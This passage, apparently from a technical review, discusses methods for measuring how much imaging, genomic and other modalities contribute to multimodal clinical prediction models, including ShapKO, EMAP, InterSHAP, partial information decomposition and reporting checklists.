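Kamalov notes that phantom attribution can include this kind of information as well as credit for invented values, and that his data can't separate the two. But in his main experiment, every patient had taken all the tests and he hid some results by design, so a missing result carried no information about the patient. Informative ordering therefore probably explains little of the 12% to 23%, though it could matter much more in ordinary hospital records.

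### Training a model to cope without its strongest modality

One remedy for both collapse and missing data is to hide modalities at random during training, so that the model has to learn from whatever remains. Nizam, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapKO*, adjust how often they hide each one:

1. Start by hiding each modality at a base rate. With three modalities the rate is about 21%, so that all three stay visible about half the time.
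2. After a set number of training rounds, test the current model on validation patients with every subset of modalities.
3. Calculate each modality's Shapley value from those scores.
4. Hide modalities with high values more often and those with low values less often, within fixed limits.
5. Continue training and repeat the adjustment.

ShapKO was tested on detecting significant prostate cancer from three kinds of MRI sequence. T2-weighted images show anatomy, diffusion-weighted images show how freely water moves, and ADC maps quantify that movement. The table gives the average AUC over five folds.

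| Sequences available | Standard training | Fixed hiding rate | ShapKO |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2-weighted only | 0.656 | 0.685 | 0.663 |
| ADC only | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.739 |
| Diffusion-weighted only | 0.773 | 0.818 | 0.842 |
| ADC + diffusion-weighted | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.878 |
| All three | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.887 |

ShapKO helped even when no sequence was missing, raising the AUC by 0.056 over standard training. But the gains were uneven, and a fixed hiding rate worked better when only the weakest sequence was available. Scores also varied between folds, with standard deviations of up to 0.14 for ShapKO. In a second experiment, on predicting survival from scans, slides, genomic data and demographics, the gains were modest, and performance with all four modalities stayed close to that of standard training. In a third experiment, ShapKO improved several predictions from health records, chest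 X-rays and clinical notes, especially when only one of these was available.

Hiding modalities during training also makes masking easier to interpret, because a fall in performance is then less likely to come from an unfamiliar input. The fall may be closer to the added value measured by retraining without the modality, although a single network still has to handle every combination of modalities.

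### Checks to run before believing a share

An analyst can start by shuffling the outcomes among the training patients, retraining the model and recalculating the shares. Shuffling breaks the link between the patients' data and their outcomes, but the shares will still add up to 100%. If imaging's share is about 70% in both models, its share in the original may reflect the number or scale of the image features. Each shuffle will produce a somewhat different split, so it is better to run several.

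Retraining without the modality then shows whether the other modalities can replace it. If masking the scan lowers the AUC by 0.08 but a model retrained without the scan performs as well as the original, the other modalities can replace it. If masking has no effect, the analyst should compare the fused model with one trained only on the scan and one trained only on the other data. A fused model that performs worse than the scan-only model has probably failed to use the scan properly.

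The analyst should also repeat the masking with at least two substitutes, such as averages and other patients' data, and vary the mask size if the method divides the input into parts. If the ranking of modalities reverses, as it did for the chest X-ray model, it isn't a stable property of the model.

Finally, the analyst should repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds. If the scan's share ranges from 20% to 70% across models that predict equally well, the modalities probably contain overlapping information, and training can produce models that rely on them in many different proportions. The average share may not be typical of any of these models, so the analyst should report the full range and the share for the model that the hospital will use.

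## Measuring interactions between modalities in a trained model

A model that simply adds the separate effects of a polygenic score and a liver scan can rely heavily on both without containing an interaction between them. Researchers often infer interactions from a network's design. *PS3* (2025), which presents a cancer survival model, argues that fusion at the final stage works poorly because it can't capture interactions. *Attention-Based Multimodal Survival Prediction with Cross-Modal Bilinear Fusion* (2026) classes the simple joining of features as additive. That is correct if a linear formula follows, but a network with hidden layers can learn interactions from the same joined features. Because the design only limits what a network can learn, an analyst has to test the trained model to find out which interactions it contains.

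### Four outputs and a choice of scale

With two modalities, the test needs four outputs for each patient:

interaction = v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither)

Here v(first) is the model's output when it receives the patient's real data for the first modality and a substitute for the second, as in masking. The result is zero if the two modalities' effects are additive.

Whether the effects of two modalities add up depends on the scale of the model's output. If a model multiplies a person's odds of diabetes by 3 for a high polygenic score and by 4 for a fatty liver on imaging, the two effects add on the log-odds scale but generally not on the probability scale.

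| Invented example | Predicted risk | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.0% | −2.94 |
| High polygenic score only | 13.6% | −1.85 |
| Fatty liver only | 17.4% | −1.56 |
| Both | 38.7% | −0.46 |
| Interaction | 12.7 points | 0 |

The model has no interaction on the log-odds scale but a large one on the probability scale. A model that added probabilities instead of log-odds would predict a risk of 26.0% for the person with both. Its interaction would be zero on the probability scale and −0.59 on the log-odds scale.

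A classifier usually adds up its evidence in log-odds and converts the total to a probability at the end, so log-odds are better for testing whether the network learned more than a sum of separate effects. Probabilities matter more for decisions. In the example, a fatty liver raises the risk by 12 points in someone with a low polygenic score and by 25 points in someone with a high one, so a clinic with few scanning slots might scan the person with the high score first. The same issue arises in survival models, because effects that add up in the log of the risk multiply in the risk itself.

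The value v can also be a performance measure, as in the Shapley calculations for retrained models. The interaction is then 0.80 − 0.80 − 0.80 + 0.50 = −0.30 for the duplicated liver-fat tests and +0.50 for the two markers that predict only in combination. Shapley values alone could not distinguish these two cases. But the −0.30 does not reflect an interaction in a model's output, since none of the three liver-fat models has one. The AUC's compressed scale also lowers the result. Two independent, normally distributed markers with AUCs of 0.60 and 0.70 would reach about 0.72 together, which gives an interaction of −0.08 even though the markers do not overlap. The rest of this section is about interactions in model outputs.

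### EMAP

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, proposed replacing a model with its closest additive version and checking whether performance falls. They called the method empirical multimodally-additive function projection, or EMAP, and developed it for models of text and images:

1. Run the model on every combination of one case's text with another case's image, including the mismatched ones. With N cases, this gives N² outputs.
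2. Average the outputs for each text over all images, and for each image over all texts.
3. For each real pair, add the text's average to the image's average and subtract the overall average.
4. Compare the performance of these additive predictions with that of the original model.

Their worked example has three cases, with outputs in log-odds. The real pairs are on the diagonal.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
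|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

For the first case, the additive prediction is −0.40 + 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.8, compared with the original −1.3. The other two change from 3.0 to 2.1 and from 0.7 to 0.5. The model contains interactions, but removing them doesn't change any of the yes/no answers, because every prediction keeps its sign. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function comes closer to the model's outputs in squared error over all the combinations.

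The first tests of EMAP used tasks that require interactions. On artificial data where neither input was informative alone, applying EMAP reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to guessing. On a benchmark of questions about pictures, it reduced accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%.

They then tested seven tasks based on social-media posts, such as judging the mood of a tweet with a picture. On six of them, the best model lost at most 0.2 points when they removed its interactions, and on the seventh it lost 2.4. In one of the mood tasks, a flexible classifier had an accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 76.1% for a linear model. The classifier's additive version reached 80.7%, so nearly all of the gain, which many researchers would have credited to interactions, came from using the text and the picture better separately.

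EMAP works equally well with scans and blood panels, but it needs 250,000 predictions for 500 patients because it pairs each patient's scan with every patient's blood panel. It has the same weakness as shuffling, since many of these combinations would be very unlikely in a real patient.

### InterSHAP step by step

EMAP needs known outcomes and gives no result for an interaction that doesn't affect performance. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, introduced InterSHAP, which measures how much of the model's output comes from interactions. With two modalities, it works as follows:

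1. Calculate the four outputs for each patient. Other patients' data stand in for a missing modality, and the result is an average over several such substitutes.
2. Calculate the interaction with the formula above.
3. Calculate each modality's main effect, which is its Shapley value minus half the interaction. This simplifies to v(that modality alone) − v(neither).
4. Average the interaction and the two main effects over all patients, then drop any minus signs.
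5. Divide the interaction by the sum of all three numbers.

In the diabetes example, the person with both risk factors has main effects of 8.6 and 12.4 percentage points and an interaction of 12.7 percentage points. The interaction is 38% of the total when effects are measured in probability, but 0% when they are measured in log-odds. Wenderoth and colleagues used the probability of the model's most probable class, so some of the interaction they report could come from the probability scale.

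With more than two modalities, the interaction between i and j can depend on which others are present. InterSHAP uses the Shapley interaction index, which averages over those possibilities:

φᵢⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (k − |S| − 2)! / (2 × (k − 1)!)] × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, and k is the number of modalities. With three modalities, the index gives equal weight to the interaction between i and j when the third modality is missing and when it is present. The 2 in the denominator splits the interaction equally between i and j, and InterSHAP adds the halves back together.

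InterSHAP's overall score averages interaction values across patients before taking absolute values, so opposite interactions in different patients can cancel out. For an individual patient, InterSHAP uses the absolute values directly. These local scores can differ substantially from the overall score.

### Tests with a known answer

To test the measure, Wenderoth and colleagues generated artificial datasets of 20,000 cases, each with two modalities of about 100 features. The outcome was positive if exactly one of two hidden yes/no values was "yes", a rule known as XOR. They varied where in the data the information about these values was.

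| Location of the two hidden values | InterSHAP for the exact rule | InterSHAP for a trained early-fusion network |
|---|---|---|
| Both in one modality | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| One in each modality | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| Both in both modalities | not tested | 38.6% |
| Nowhere (random outcomes) | not tested | 57.8% |

The first two rows show the results a correct measure should give. In the third, either modality alone would have been enough, but the network presumably took part of its information from each and combined it. A model can therefore have a large interaction between modalities that the task doesn't require.

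In the last row, the network performed at chance, but more than half of its output came from interactions it had fitted to noise. Removing them with EMAP changed performance by only 0.6 points. InterSHAP measures how much interactions change the predictions, whether or not those changes improve performance.

With one hidden value in each modality, InterSHAP fell from 98.0% for two modalities to 88.8% for three and 64.1% for four. Wenderoth and colleagues attribute this to how they extended the rule and to networks that learned it less well. But they can't rule out that a pairwise index fails to capture some of the interaction among three or four modalities.

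### Cells and intensive-care patients

Wenderoth and colleagues also tested two medical datasets. The first had RNA and protein measurements from 7,132 blood-forming cells of four types. Interactions made up 1.9% of the output with early fusion, 1.5% with intermediate fusion and 0.4% with late fusion, and removing them didn't lower performance.

The overall percentage hid a large difference between cell types. When the model identified a cell as a B-cell precursor, the average probability rose from 0.007 to 0.529, and the interaction accounted for 0.45 of that rise. Some of the interaction comes from the probability scale, because two pieces of evidence for a rare class each have little visible effect until combined. But effects that added up in log-odds would produce an interaction of only about 0.07, so the scale probably explains a small part. Only 97 cells in the dataset were of this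 type, so the result needs confirmation in more cells.

The second dataset, MIMIC-III, had 36,212 records from intensive-care patients. One modality was five fixed facts about each patient, such as age, and the other was 12 measurements taken hourly for a day. Interactions made up 1.2% and 6.8% of the output in two networks that predicted a group of diagnoses, and 11.0% and 12.3% in two networks that predicted time of death.

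These percentages come from poor models. For the diagnoses, the fused networks had F1 scores of 57 and 58, while a model using a single modality scored 81. For predicting death, removing the interactions raised one network's F1 score by 0.8 points and lowered the other's by 0.9, although their InterSHAP values were nearly the same. A clinical team should therefore report EMAP alongside InterSHAP.

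### Slides and gene expression in glioma

*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) adapted the method to survival prediction. It used data from 575 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas who had glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 195 of them died during follow-up. The data for each patient were pathology slides and the activity of 12,778 genes. Separate encoders turned each modality into 2,048 numbers, and four kinds of network fused them. The networks output the log of the risk, so that the multiplication built into survival models wasn't counted as an interaction.

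| Fusion design | C-index | Reported interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion: joins the features | 0.636 | 4.8% |
| Cross-attention: each modality weights the other's features | 0.814 | 3.0% |
| Bilinear: multiplies the two sets of features | 0.819 | 3.7% |
| Gated: learns how much weight to give each modality | 0.807 | 4.5% |

The reported percentages are questionable because the paper's printed formulas differ from InterSHAP's. In the paper's worked example, the model outputs 0 with neither modality, 0.4 with slides, 0.6 with gene expression and 1.05 with both. The Shapley values are 0.425 for slides and 0.625 for gene expression, which already sum to 1.05. The paper gives the gene expression value as 0.6, then adds half the interaction, 0.025, to reach the same total, and reports the interaction's share as 2.4%. Under InterSHAP's definition, the main effects are 0.40 and 0.60 and the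 interaction is 0.05, so the correct share is 4.8%.

The printed formulas would also give a pure XOR rule an interaction of one third, because they count the interaction once by itself and again inside each Shapley value. Swift and colleagues report 99.7% for XOR, so their code presumably differs from the text. If the code did follow the printed formulas, the true percentages would be roughly twice those in the table, or about 6% to 10%, and interactions would still be a small part of the output.

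The choice of substitute made a larger difference. In the cross-attention network, the measured interaction was 3.03% with average values in place of a missing modality, 3.51% with another patient's data, and 12.13% with zeros. Zeros are unlike any input in the network's training data, so interaction percentages from papers that mask with zeros could be several times too high.

Swift and colleagues emphasize that the better models had equal or lower interaction. I find this unconvincing, because with only four models, a rank correlation at least as strong as −0.80, in either direction, would arise by chance about a third of the time. The pattern also depends mostly on the early-fusion network, which performed far worse than the others. In a separate ten-fold check, the same design had an interaction of 1.05% instead of 4.82%, and Swift and colleagues don't explain the difference. Using 1.05%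 would change the correlation to +0.4.

The more reliable result is that all four percentages were low, even for the bilinear network, which multiplies the modalities. Such a network can behave almost additively if each factor varies little around a large average, although Swift and colleagues argue that it can't suppress its interactions. For example, if two factors are both 10, raising one to 11 increases their product from 100 to 110, and raising both increases it to 121. The two main effects are 10 each and the interaction is 1, which is 4.8% of the total increase.

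Patients with above-median interaction scores had a median survival of 33.6 months, compared with 114.0 months for the rest. Swift and colleagues warn against treating the score as a new prognostic marker, since it comes from the model's predictions. The high-interaction patients were also older and more likely to have glioblastoma, the most aggressive form of glioma.

### Interactions between parts of each modality

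A percentage for whole modalities doesn't show which gene interacts with which part of the image in the model's prediction. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) applies the Shapley interaction index to pairs of small parts, such as one image patch and one word. It samples coalitions (subsets of the parts) instead of testing them all, but with 128 samples this still took about 70 seconds per case on a laptop.

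MultiSHAP was applied to a model that diagnoses rare genetic diseases from facial photographs and text. Positive interactions, where an image patch and a word raise the output more together than separately, made up 61% of the total in Cornelia de Lange syndrome and 54% in Angelman syndrome, where facial features are less distinctive. A higher share for the more distinctive face is plausible, but MultiSHAP replaces missing patches with zeros, the same substitute that inflated the glioma estimate. Positive interactions also don't indicate that an answer is correct, since they made up 62% of the total for one everyday picture that the model got wrong.

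Slides and genes are harder to divide in this way. Swift and colleagues estimated that measuring interactions between slide patches would take more than 50,000 runs of the model per patient, and their results for groups of genes changed with the random seed. A clinical team would probably do better with a few parts chosen in advance, such as liver fat and a group of blood fats.

### What a low percentage can mean

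The simplest explanation for a low percentage is that the biology is additive on the chosen scale. Slides and gene expression may each provide separate information about survival, or their information may overlap, as it does for the two liver-fat tests.

The encoders may also have removed the interaction before fusion. In the glioma study, Swift and colleagues used a slide encoder originally trained on everyday photographs and averaged its features over the whole slide. If a gene's effect depends on how cells are arranged in one part of the tumour, averaging would remove most of that pattern. They acknowledge that training the encoders together might reveal more interaction.

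There may also be too few patients for the model to learn an interaction. Suppose two independent yes/no markers each divide the patients in half. The standard error for their interaction is twice that for either marker's average effect, so detecting an interaction the same size as the average effect takes four times as many patients. Detecting an interaction half that size takes 16 times as many. Swift and colleagues argue that a C-index of 0.82 makes underfitting unlikely, but with only 195 deaths, a network could reach that score from strong separate effects and still miss a moderate interaction.

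Hessel and Lee considered similar explanations for their social-media results, and added that weak unimodal models can hide interactions. The training method also affects how much interaction is measured. *InfMasking* (Wen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) added a training objective that hides random parts of each modality and requires the fused features to stay consistent. On a dataset of images and text labelled for hateful content, average InterSHAP over eight runs rose from 0.25% to 8.91%, and accuracy in the main comparison rose from 64.1% to 70.0%. On MIMIC data, InterSHAP rose only from 1.19% to 1.67%. *MSCR* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also raised InterSHAP, by rewarding a network for beating the average of its unimodal predictions. A low InterSHAP in one trained model therefore doesn't prove that the data contain no useful interaction.

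Swift and colleagues suggest that simple fusion may be enough for glioma, and that hospitals could train the slide and gene models separately. A team could test this by training a late-fusion model and comparing its C-index with the cross-attention network's on the same patients. Their study used late fusion only to confirm that InterSHAP gives zero for an additive model. Early fusion, the study's simplest full network, had the lowest C-index.

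A simulation can show whether a low InterSHAP percentage reflects the biology or the method. The team keeps the patients' real slides and gene data, generates artificial survival times that include an interaction of known size, and retrains the whole model, including any encoders the team trained itself. If InterSHAP stays near 3%, the original analysis could not have detected a real interaction of that size.

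## Measuring shared, unique and joint information in the data

InterSHAP and EMAP measure interactions in a trained model, so a low score may reflect how the model was trained rather than the patient data. Researchers can instead use information theory to measure how much information the modalities contain about the outcome, and how much of it is shared between modalities, unique to one, or available only when modalities are combined.

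### Mutual information in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome Y is before anyone runs a test:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A disease that affects half of all patients has an entropy of 1 bit, the most a yes/no outcome can have. A disease that affects 8% has only 0.40 bits, because a guess of "no" is usually right. The mutual information between a test X and the outcome is the average amount by which the result reduces this uncertainty:

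I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Mutual information is zero only if the test and the outcome are independent, so it can detect any kind of relationship. It also equals the largest fall in log-loss that any predictor could achieve with the test, divided by ln 2 to convert it to bits. In the earlier invented example, where 80 of 1,000 patients fell ill, the clinical variables supplied about 0.049 bits and the metabolite score added another 0.009. (Jin and colleagues' relative entropy measures the same kind of addition, on a different scale.)

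### Three equations for four unknowns

In 2010 Williams and Beer proposed partial information decomposition, which splits the information in two modalities into four parts. For a genomic input G and a metabolomic input M, the equations are

I(G,M;Y) = R + U_G + U_M + S

I(G;Y) = R + U_G

I(M;Y) = R + U_M

R is redundant information, which either modality can supply on its own. U_G and U_M are unique information, which only one modality supplies. S is synergistic information, which is available only when both modalities are known.

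An analyst can estimate the three quantities on the left from data, but the right side has four unknowns, so the equations have more than one solution. For example, subtracting 0.1 bits from each unique part and adding 0.1 bits to both R and S leaves all three equations true. To get a single answer, researchers have to choose a definition for one of the parts, usually R.

The equations still determine the difference R − S, which equals I(G;Y) + I(M;Y) − I(G,M;Y), so all definitions agree on whether redundancy or synergy is larger. The information that G adds to M is U_G + S, so measuring added value can't separate unique information from synergy.

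Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, brought the decomposition into multimodal learning with a definition that Bertschinger and colleagues had proposed. The definition compares the real patients with imaginary populations q. In each of these, G and M have their real relationships with the outcome, but different people may have different combinations of the two. Then

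S = I(G,M;Y) − the smallest possible I_q(G,M;Y)

U_G = the smallest possible I_q(G;Y | M)

and R is I(G;Y) − U_G. Only synergy depends on which combinations real patients have. In principle, a team could therefore estimate the redundant and unique parts from one cohort with genotypes and another with metabolites. Synergy is harder. The survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) reports that without outcomes for patients who have both modalities, researchers can generally only put bounds on it.

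### Three small cases

Suppose a gene variant is present or absent and a metabolite level is high or low, each with probability one half. The table shows the information, in bits, for three ways they could relate to a disease.

| Who has the disease | Variant alone | Metabolite alone | Both | R | U_G | U_M | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the variant, and they all have a high level | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
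| People with exactly one of the two (XOR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| People with both (AND) | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second and third cases, the variant and the metabolite are independent. The first two cases each have only one solution without negative parts, so their solutions don't depend on the definition.

In the AND case, a quarter of people are ill, which gives an entropy of 0.811 bits, and the two tests together remove all of it. Someone without the variant is certainly well, while someone with it has a 50% risk. The variant alone therefore leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty and supplies 0.311. To find the synergy, we look for the population in which the two tests are least informative together. For 400 people, it is this one:

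| Variant | Metabolite | Real population | Rearranged population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Low | 100 well | 200 well |
| Absent | High | 100 well | nobody |
| Present | Low | 100 well | nobody |
| Present | High | 100 ill | 100 well, 100 ill |

Each test alone performs the same in both populations. In the rearranged population, the two tests always agree, so the second adds nothing and the joint information is 0.311 bits. The joint information in the real population is 0.5 bits higher, and this difference is the synergy. All 0.311 bits are redundant under this definition, because either test can replace the other in the rearranged population.

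### Why researchers dispute the definition

In *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026) compare several definitions of redundancy for the AND case with two independent tests. Depending on the definition, the redundancy can be 0, 0.08 or 0.311 bits, with a synergy of 0.19, 0.27 or 0.5 bits respectively. They consider both extremes defensible, because the three mutual informations don't show whether the two tests supply the same content. One could argue that the tests share information because a negative result on either rules out the disease, or that they share none because neither result helps to predict the other.

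*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) describes at least 19 approaches, with no consensus among researchers. Williams and Beer's measure drew criticism because it gives one bit of redundancy when the outcome simply records two independent coin tosses. The Bertschinger definition gives zero in that case.

The choice also matters for ordinary clinical scores. Suppose a polygenic score and a metabolite score are independent and normally distributed, have additive effects on liver fat, and correlate with it at 0.3 and 0.5. Together they provide 0.300 bits of information about liver fat.

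| Definition | Redundant | Unique to polygenic score | Unique to metabolite score | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.068 | 0 | 0.140 | 0.092 |
| Smallest possible redundancy | 0 | 0.068 | 0.208 | 0.024 |

When the data are normally distributed and the outcome is a single number, the Bertschinger definition always assigns zero unique information to the weaker input. A reader who saw only this result might drop the polygenic score, even though adding it to the metabolite score provides another 0.092 bits of information about the outcome.

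Both rows also contain synergy, even though the effects are purely additive. The polygenic score explains 9% of all the variation in liver fat but 12% of the variation that the metabolites leave unexplained, so it is more informative once the metabolites are known. Synergy in this sense doesn't require the kind of interaction that InterSHAP measures. Even in the AND case, a logistic regression without an interaction term can predict the disease almost perfectly. Van Santen and colleagues simulated additive logistic models and found synergy in 86% of them under a common definition, which sets R to the information that the less informative modality provides on its own.

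A team can make a conservative claim of synergy by reporting the smallest value that any decomposition without negative parts allows, which is 0.024 bits here. The smallest values for unique information are 0 bits for the polygenic score and 0.140 bits for the metabolite score. To test for an interaction on the log-odds scale, the team can group the measurements into categories and run a likelihood-ratio test for a three-way term.

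### Estimates for scans and gene panels

With yes/no tests, an analyst can count the patients in each combination. With thousands of image features, almost every patient has a unique combination, so counting doesn't work. Liang and colleagues proposed two methods. The first, CVX, sorts each modality into at most about 100 groups and solves the minimisation exactly. The second, BATCH, uses neural networks:

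1. Train a separate model to predict the outcome from each modality.
2. Take a batch of patients and have a network assign a probability to every pairing of one patient's scan with another patient's genes, for each possible outcome.
3. Rescale these probabilities until each modality predicts the outcome as it did in step 1.
4. Adjust the network towards the pairing with the most redundancy, and repeat with new batches.
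5. Use the final pairing to calculate the four parts.

Both methods give the exact answers for XOR and AND, but they do much worse on simulated data with many features, where the true values are known by design. Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, tested a newer method, Flow-PID, on the same kinds of data.

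| The simulated data contain only | True value (bits) | CVX | BATCH | Flow-PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant information | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Information unique to the first modality | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Synergistic information | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

All three methods identify the main type of information, but they underestimate its amount, especially for synergy. In the last row, BATCH and Flow-PID also report 0.11 and 0.12 bits of redundancy that doesn't exist.

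Zhao and colleagues proved that if each modality and the outcome follow a joint normal distribution, the least informative pairing is also normal. Flow-PID uses this result to search only over the correlations between the two modalities' noise. Real data are rarely normal, so Flow-PID first trains normalizing flows, which are reversible neural networks that reshape data towards a normal distribution. Because the reshaping is reversible, it loses no information.

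### Results from patients

Liang and colleagues applied their methods to three clinical datasets. In the MIMIC intensive-care records, one modality had 0.17 bits of unique information and the other had none, with 0.05 bits of redundancy and 0.01 bits of synergy. This fits the earlier finding that a model using a single modality beat the fused networks on MIMIC.

The other two datasets combined pathology slides with mutations, gene copy numbers and gene expression from The Cancer Genome Atlas. For 479 patients with lower-grade glioma, the molecular data had 0.06 bits of unique information and the other parts were close to zero. For 209 patients with pancreatic cancer, the slides had 0.06 bits of unique information, the molecular data had 0.08 and the synergy was 0.15. Liang and colleagues point out that these results match how well unimodal and fused models perform on the two cancers. This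 match supports the broad pattern but can't confirm the number of bits.

Zhao and colleagues used Flow-PID to study breast cancer stage in the same atlas. They found 1.07 bits of information unique to microRNA, none unique to proteins, 0.41 bits redundant and 0.34 bits synergistic. They note that other research links microRNA changes to cancer progression.

The total of 1.82 bits is hard to believe. Four stages have an entropy of at most 2 bits, so the molecular data would have to identify the stage almost perfectly. Flow-PID clearly overestimates on another task, detecting whether a speaker is being sarcastic. The answer is yes or no, so it can have at most 1 bit, but the four parts Flow-PID estimates for sound and text add up to 1.88 bits. This may be because the method treats a category as a continuous quantity.

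The estimate of zero unique information for proteins is also doubtful, because it may come from the method rather than the protein data. One modality has exactly zero unique information in every real dataset in the paper's results. The Bertschinger definition gives this result when the data are normally distributed and the outcome is a single number.

### Small cohorts, features and averages

Small samples make independent measurements look related by chance. When an analyst sorts patients into groups and counts them, the resulting bias makes synergy look larger relative to redundancy. A formula from Van Santen and colleagues implies a bias of about 0.055 bits for 209 patients, a yes/no outcome and five groups per modality. With ten groups it would be roughly 0.28 bits, more than the synergy reported for pancreatic cancer. Neural estimators have different biases, so it is safest to shuffle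 the outcomes among the patients, repeat the whole estimate several times, and treat any information that remains as bias.

The estimates also depend on the features. If an encoder discards a pattern in the scan, the decomposition can't include it. Moving information between modalities changes the estimates too. Liang and colleagues described the same simulated points first by their horizontal and vertical coordinates and then by distance and angle. The total information stayed the same, but the second description had no redundancy. A clinical team could cause a similar change by dividing liver volume by body weight, since the imaging data would then contain a clinical measurement.

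Each part of the decomposition is also an average over patients. Yang, Wei and colleagues stress that one modality may be enough for some cases while other cases need both (*Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning*, 2026). So a synergy of 0.05 bits could mean a slight benefit for every patient or a large benefit for a small subgroup.

### Genomic, metabolomic and imaging data together

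With three modalities, the decomposition has 18 parts but only seven equations. One part is the information that the genes provide alone and that the metabolites and the scan also provide, but only in combination. The larger problem is that no definition of these parts can have all the properties most researchers want.

Suppose a genetic marker and a metabolite marker are independent fair coin tosses, an imaging marker shows whether they differ, and the outcome consists of all three values. Any two markers determine the third, so the outcome has 2 bits of information. Each marker alone supplies 1 bit, for a total of 3, so if no part of the information is negative, at least two of the markers must share some. But any two markers are independent and together determine the whole outcome, so it seems that no pair should share information about it.

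Rauh and colleagues first proved a contradiction of this kind. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved it from weaker assumptions and found another that arises with only two modalities. It involves three properties:

- No part is negative.
- Relabelling the data changes nothing.
- Redundancy about a two-part outcome, such as diagnosis and survival, equals the redundancy about diagnosis plus the redundancy about survival once the diagnosis is known.

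A definition can have any two of these properties, but not all three. Matthias and colleagues see this as a reason to choose which property to give up. Some researchers accept negative parts, which they interpret as misinformation. The Bertschinger definition keeps the first two properties for two modalities, so it must violate the third. Its redundancies for diagnosis and survival therefore won't generally add up.

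Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) argue in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* that no choice of properties solves the problem for three or more modalities. They constructed two systems with identical parts but different total information, so no general formula can recover the total from the parts. A pie chart dividing the information among genes, metabolites and scans could therefore look the same for two datasets that predict the outcome to different degrees. Their proposed fix works only when the outcome consists of the three inputs themselves, which is never true of a diagnosis.

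The same researchers avoid the problem in *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) by not defining redundancy for three or more modalities. They imagine replacing each modality with a copy that has the same relationship with the outcome but is otherwise independent of the other copies. The total synergy is then

I(real modalities; Y) − I(independent copies; Y)

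For normally distributed data, this requires only the covariances between the measurements. In the liver-fat example, it gives a synergy of 0.041 bits, between the two values in the table. In a simulation with five inputs and 1,000 samples, the average estimates were within about 0.003 bits of the true values, and the method identified the pair and the trio of inputs that the researchers had designed to work together. However, one of the synergy terms was negative, and the researchers have tested the method only on simulated data. The method also suits a continuous outcome such as liver fat better than a yes/no diagnosis.

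A team with all three modalities can instead merge two of them and run an ordinary two-way decomposition, such as genes against metabolites and scan combined. Van Santen and colleagues show that the upper and lower limits for two modalities remain valid for every such grouping. But the results of different comparisons may be inconsistent with each other. Three inputs allow six comparisons, three between single inputs and three between one input and the other two combined. In 21% to 79% of the study's random three-input examples, depending on the type of data, no single decomposition without negative parts could give all six comparisons their smallest possible redundancy and synergy.

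The team can also report the mutual information between the outcome and each of the seven combinations of modalities. These values still need a large sample and a good estimator, but they don't depend on any definition of redundancy. They show directly how many bits of information about the outcome the scan adds to the genes and metabolites.

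## What a study should report

Readers usually can't rerun a team's models, so they have to judge each modality's contribution from what the paper reports. Several international groups have published checklists for studies of clinical prediction models and medical AI, but a paper can follow these closely without showing whether the imaging, metabolomic or genomic data improved the predictions.

### What current guidance requires

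Four recent documents apply to many multimodal studies:

- Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 main items that authors should report when they develop or test a prediction model.
- Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, give readers 34 questions for judging how well a team developed a model and whether its performance estimates are biased.
- Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, cover studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses disease. Their STARD-AI checklist has 40 items.
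- Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues (2025), in *FUTURE-AI*, make 30 recommendations for building, testing and deploying AI tools in healthcare.

None of the four requires authors to compare a model that includes a modality with one that leaves it out. These are the closest items:

| Document | On comparing models | On missing inputs |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Item 12e: state the measures used to evaluate performance and, "if relevant", to compare models | Item 27a: explain how users should handle poor or unavailable inputs |
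| PROBAST+AI | Assessors name a comparator model when they define their own question, but none of the 34 questions mentions one | Question 4.3: did the team handle patients with missing data appropriately? |
| STARD-AI | Item 18: give the methods for estimating or comparing accuracy | Item 20: explain how the team handled missing data on the test |
| FUTURE-AI | General 4: benchmark the tool against reference AI tools or standard practice | Traceability 3: detect missing inputs once the tool is in use |

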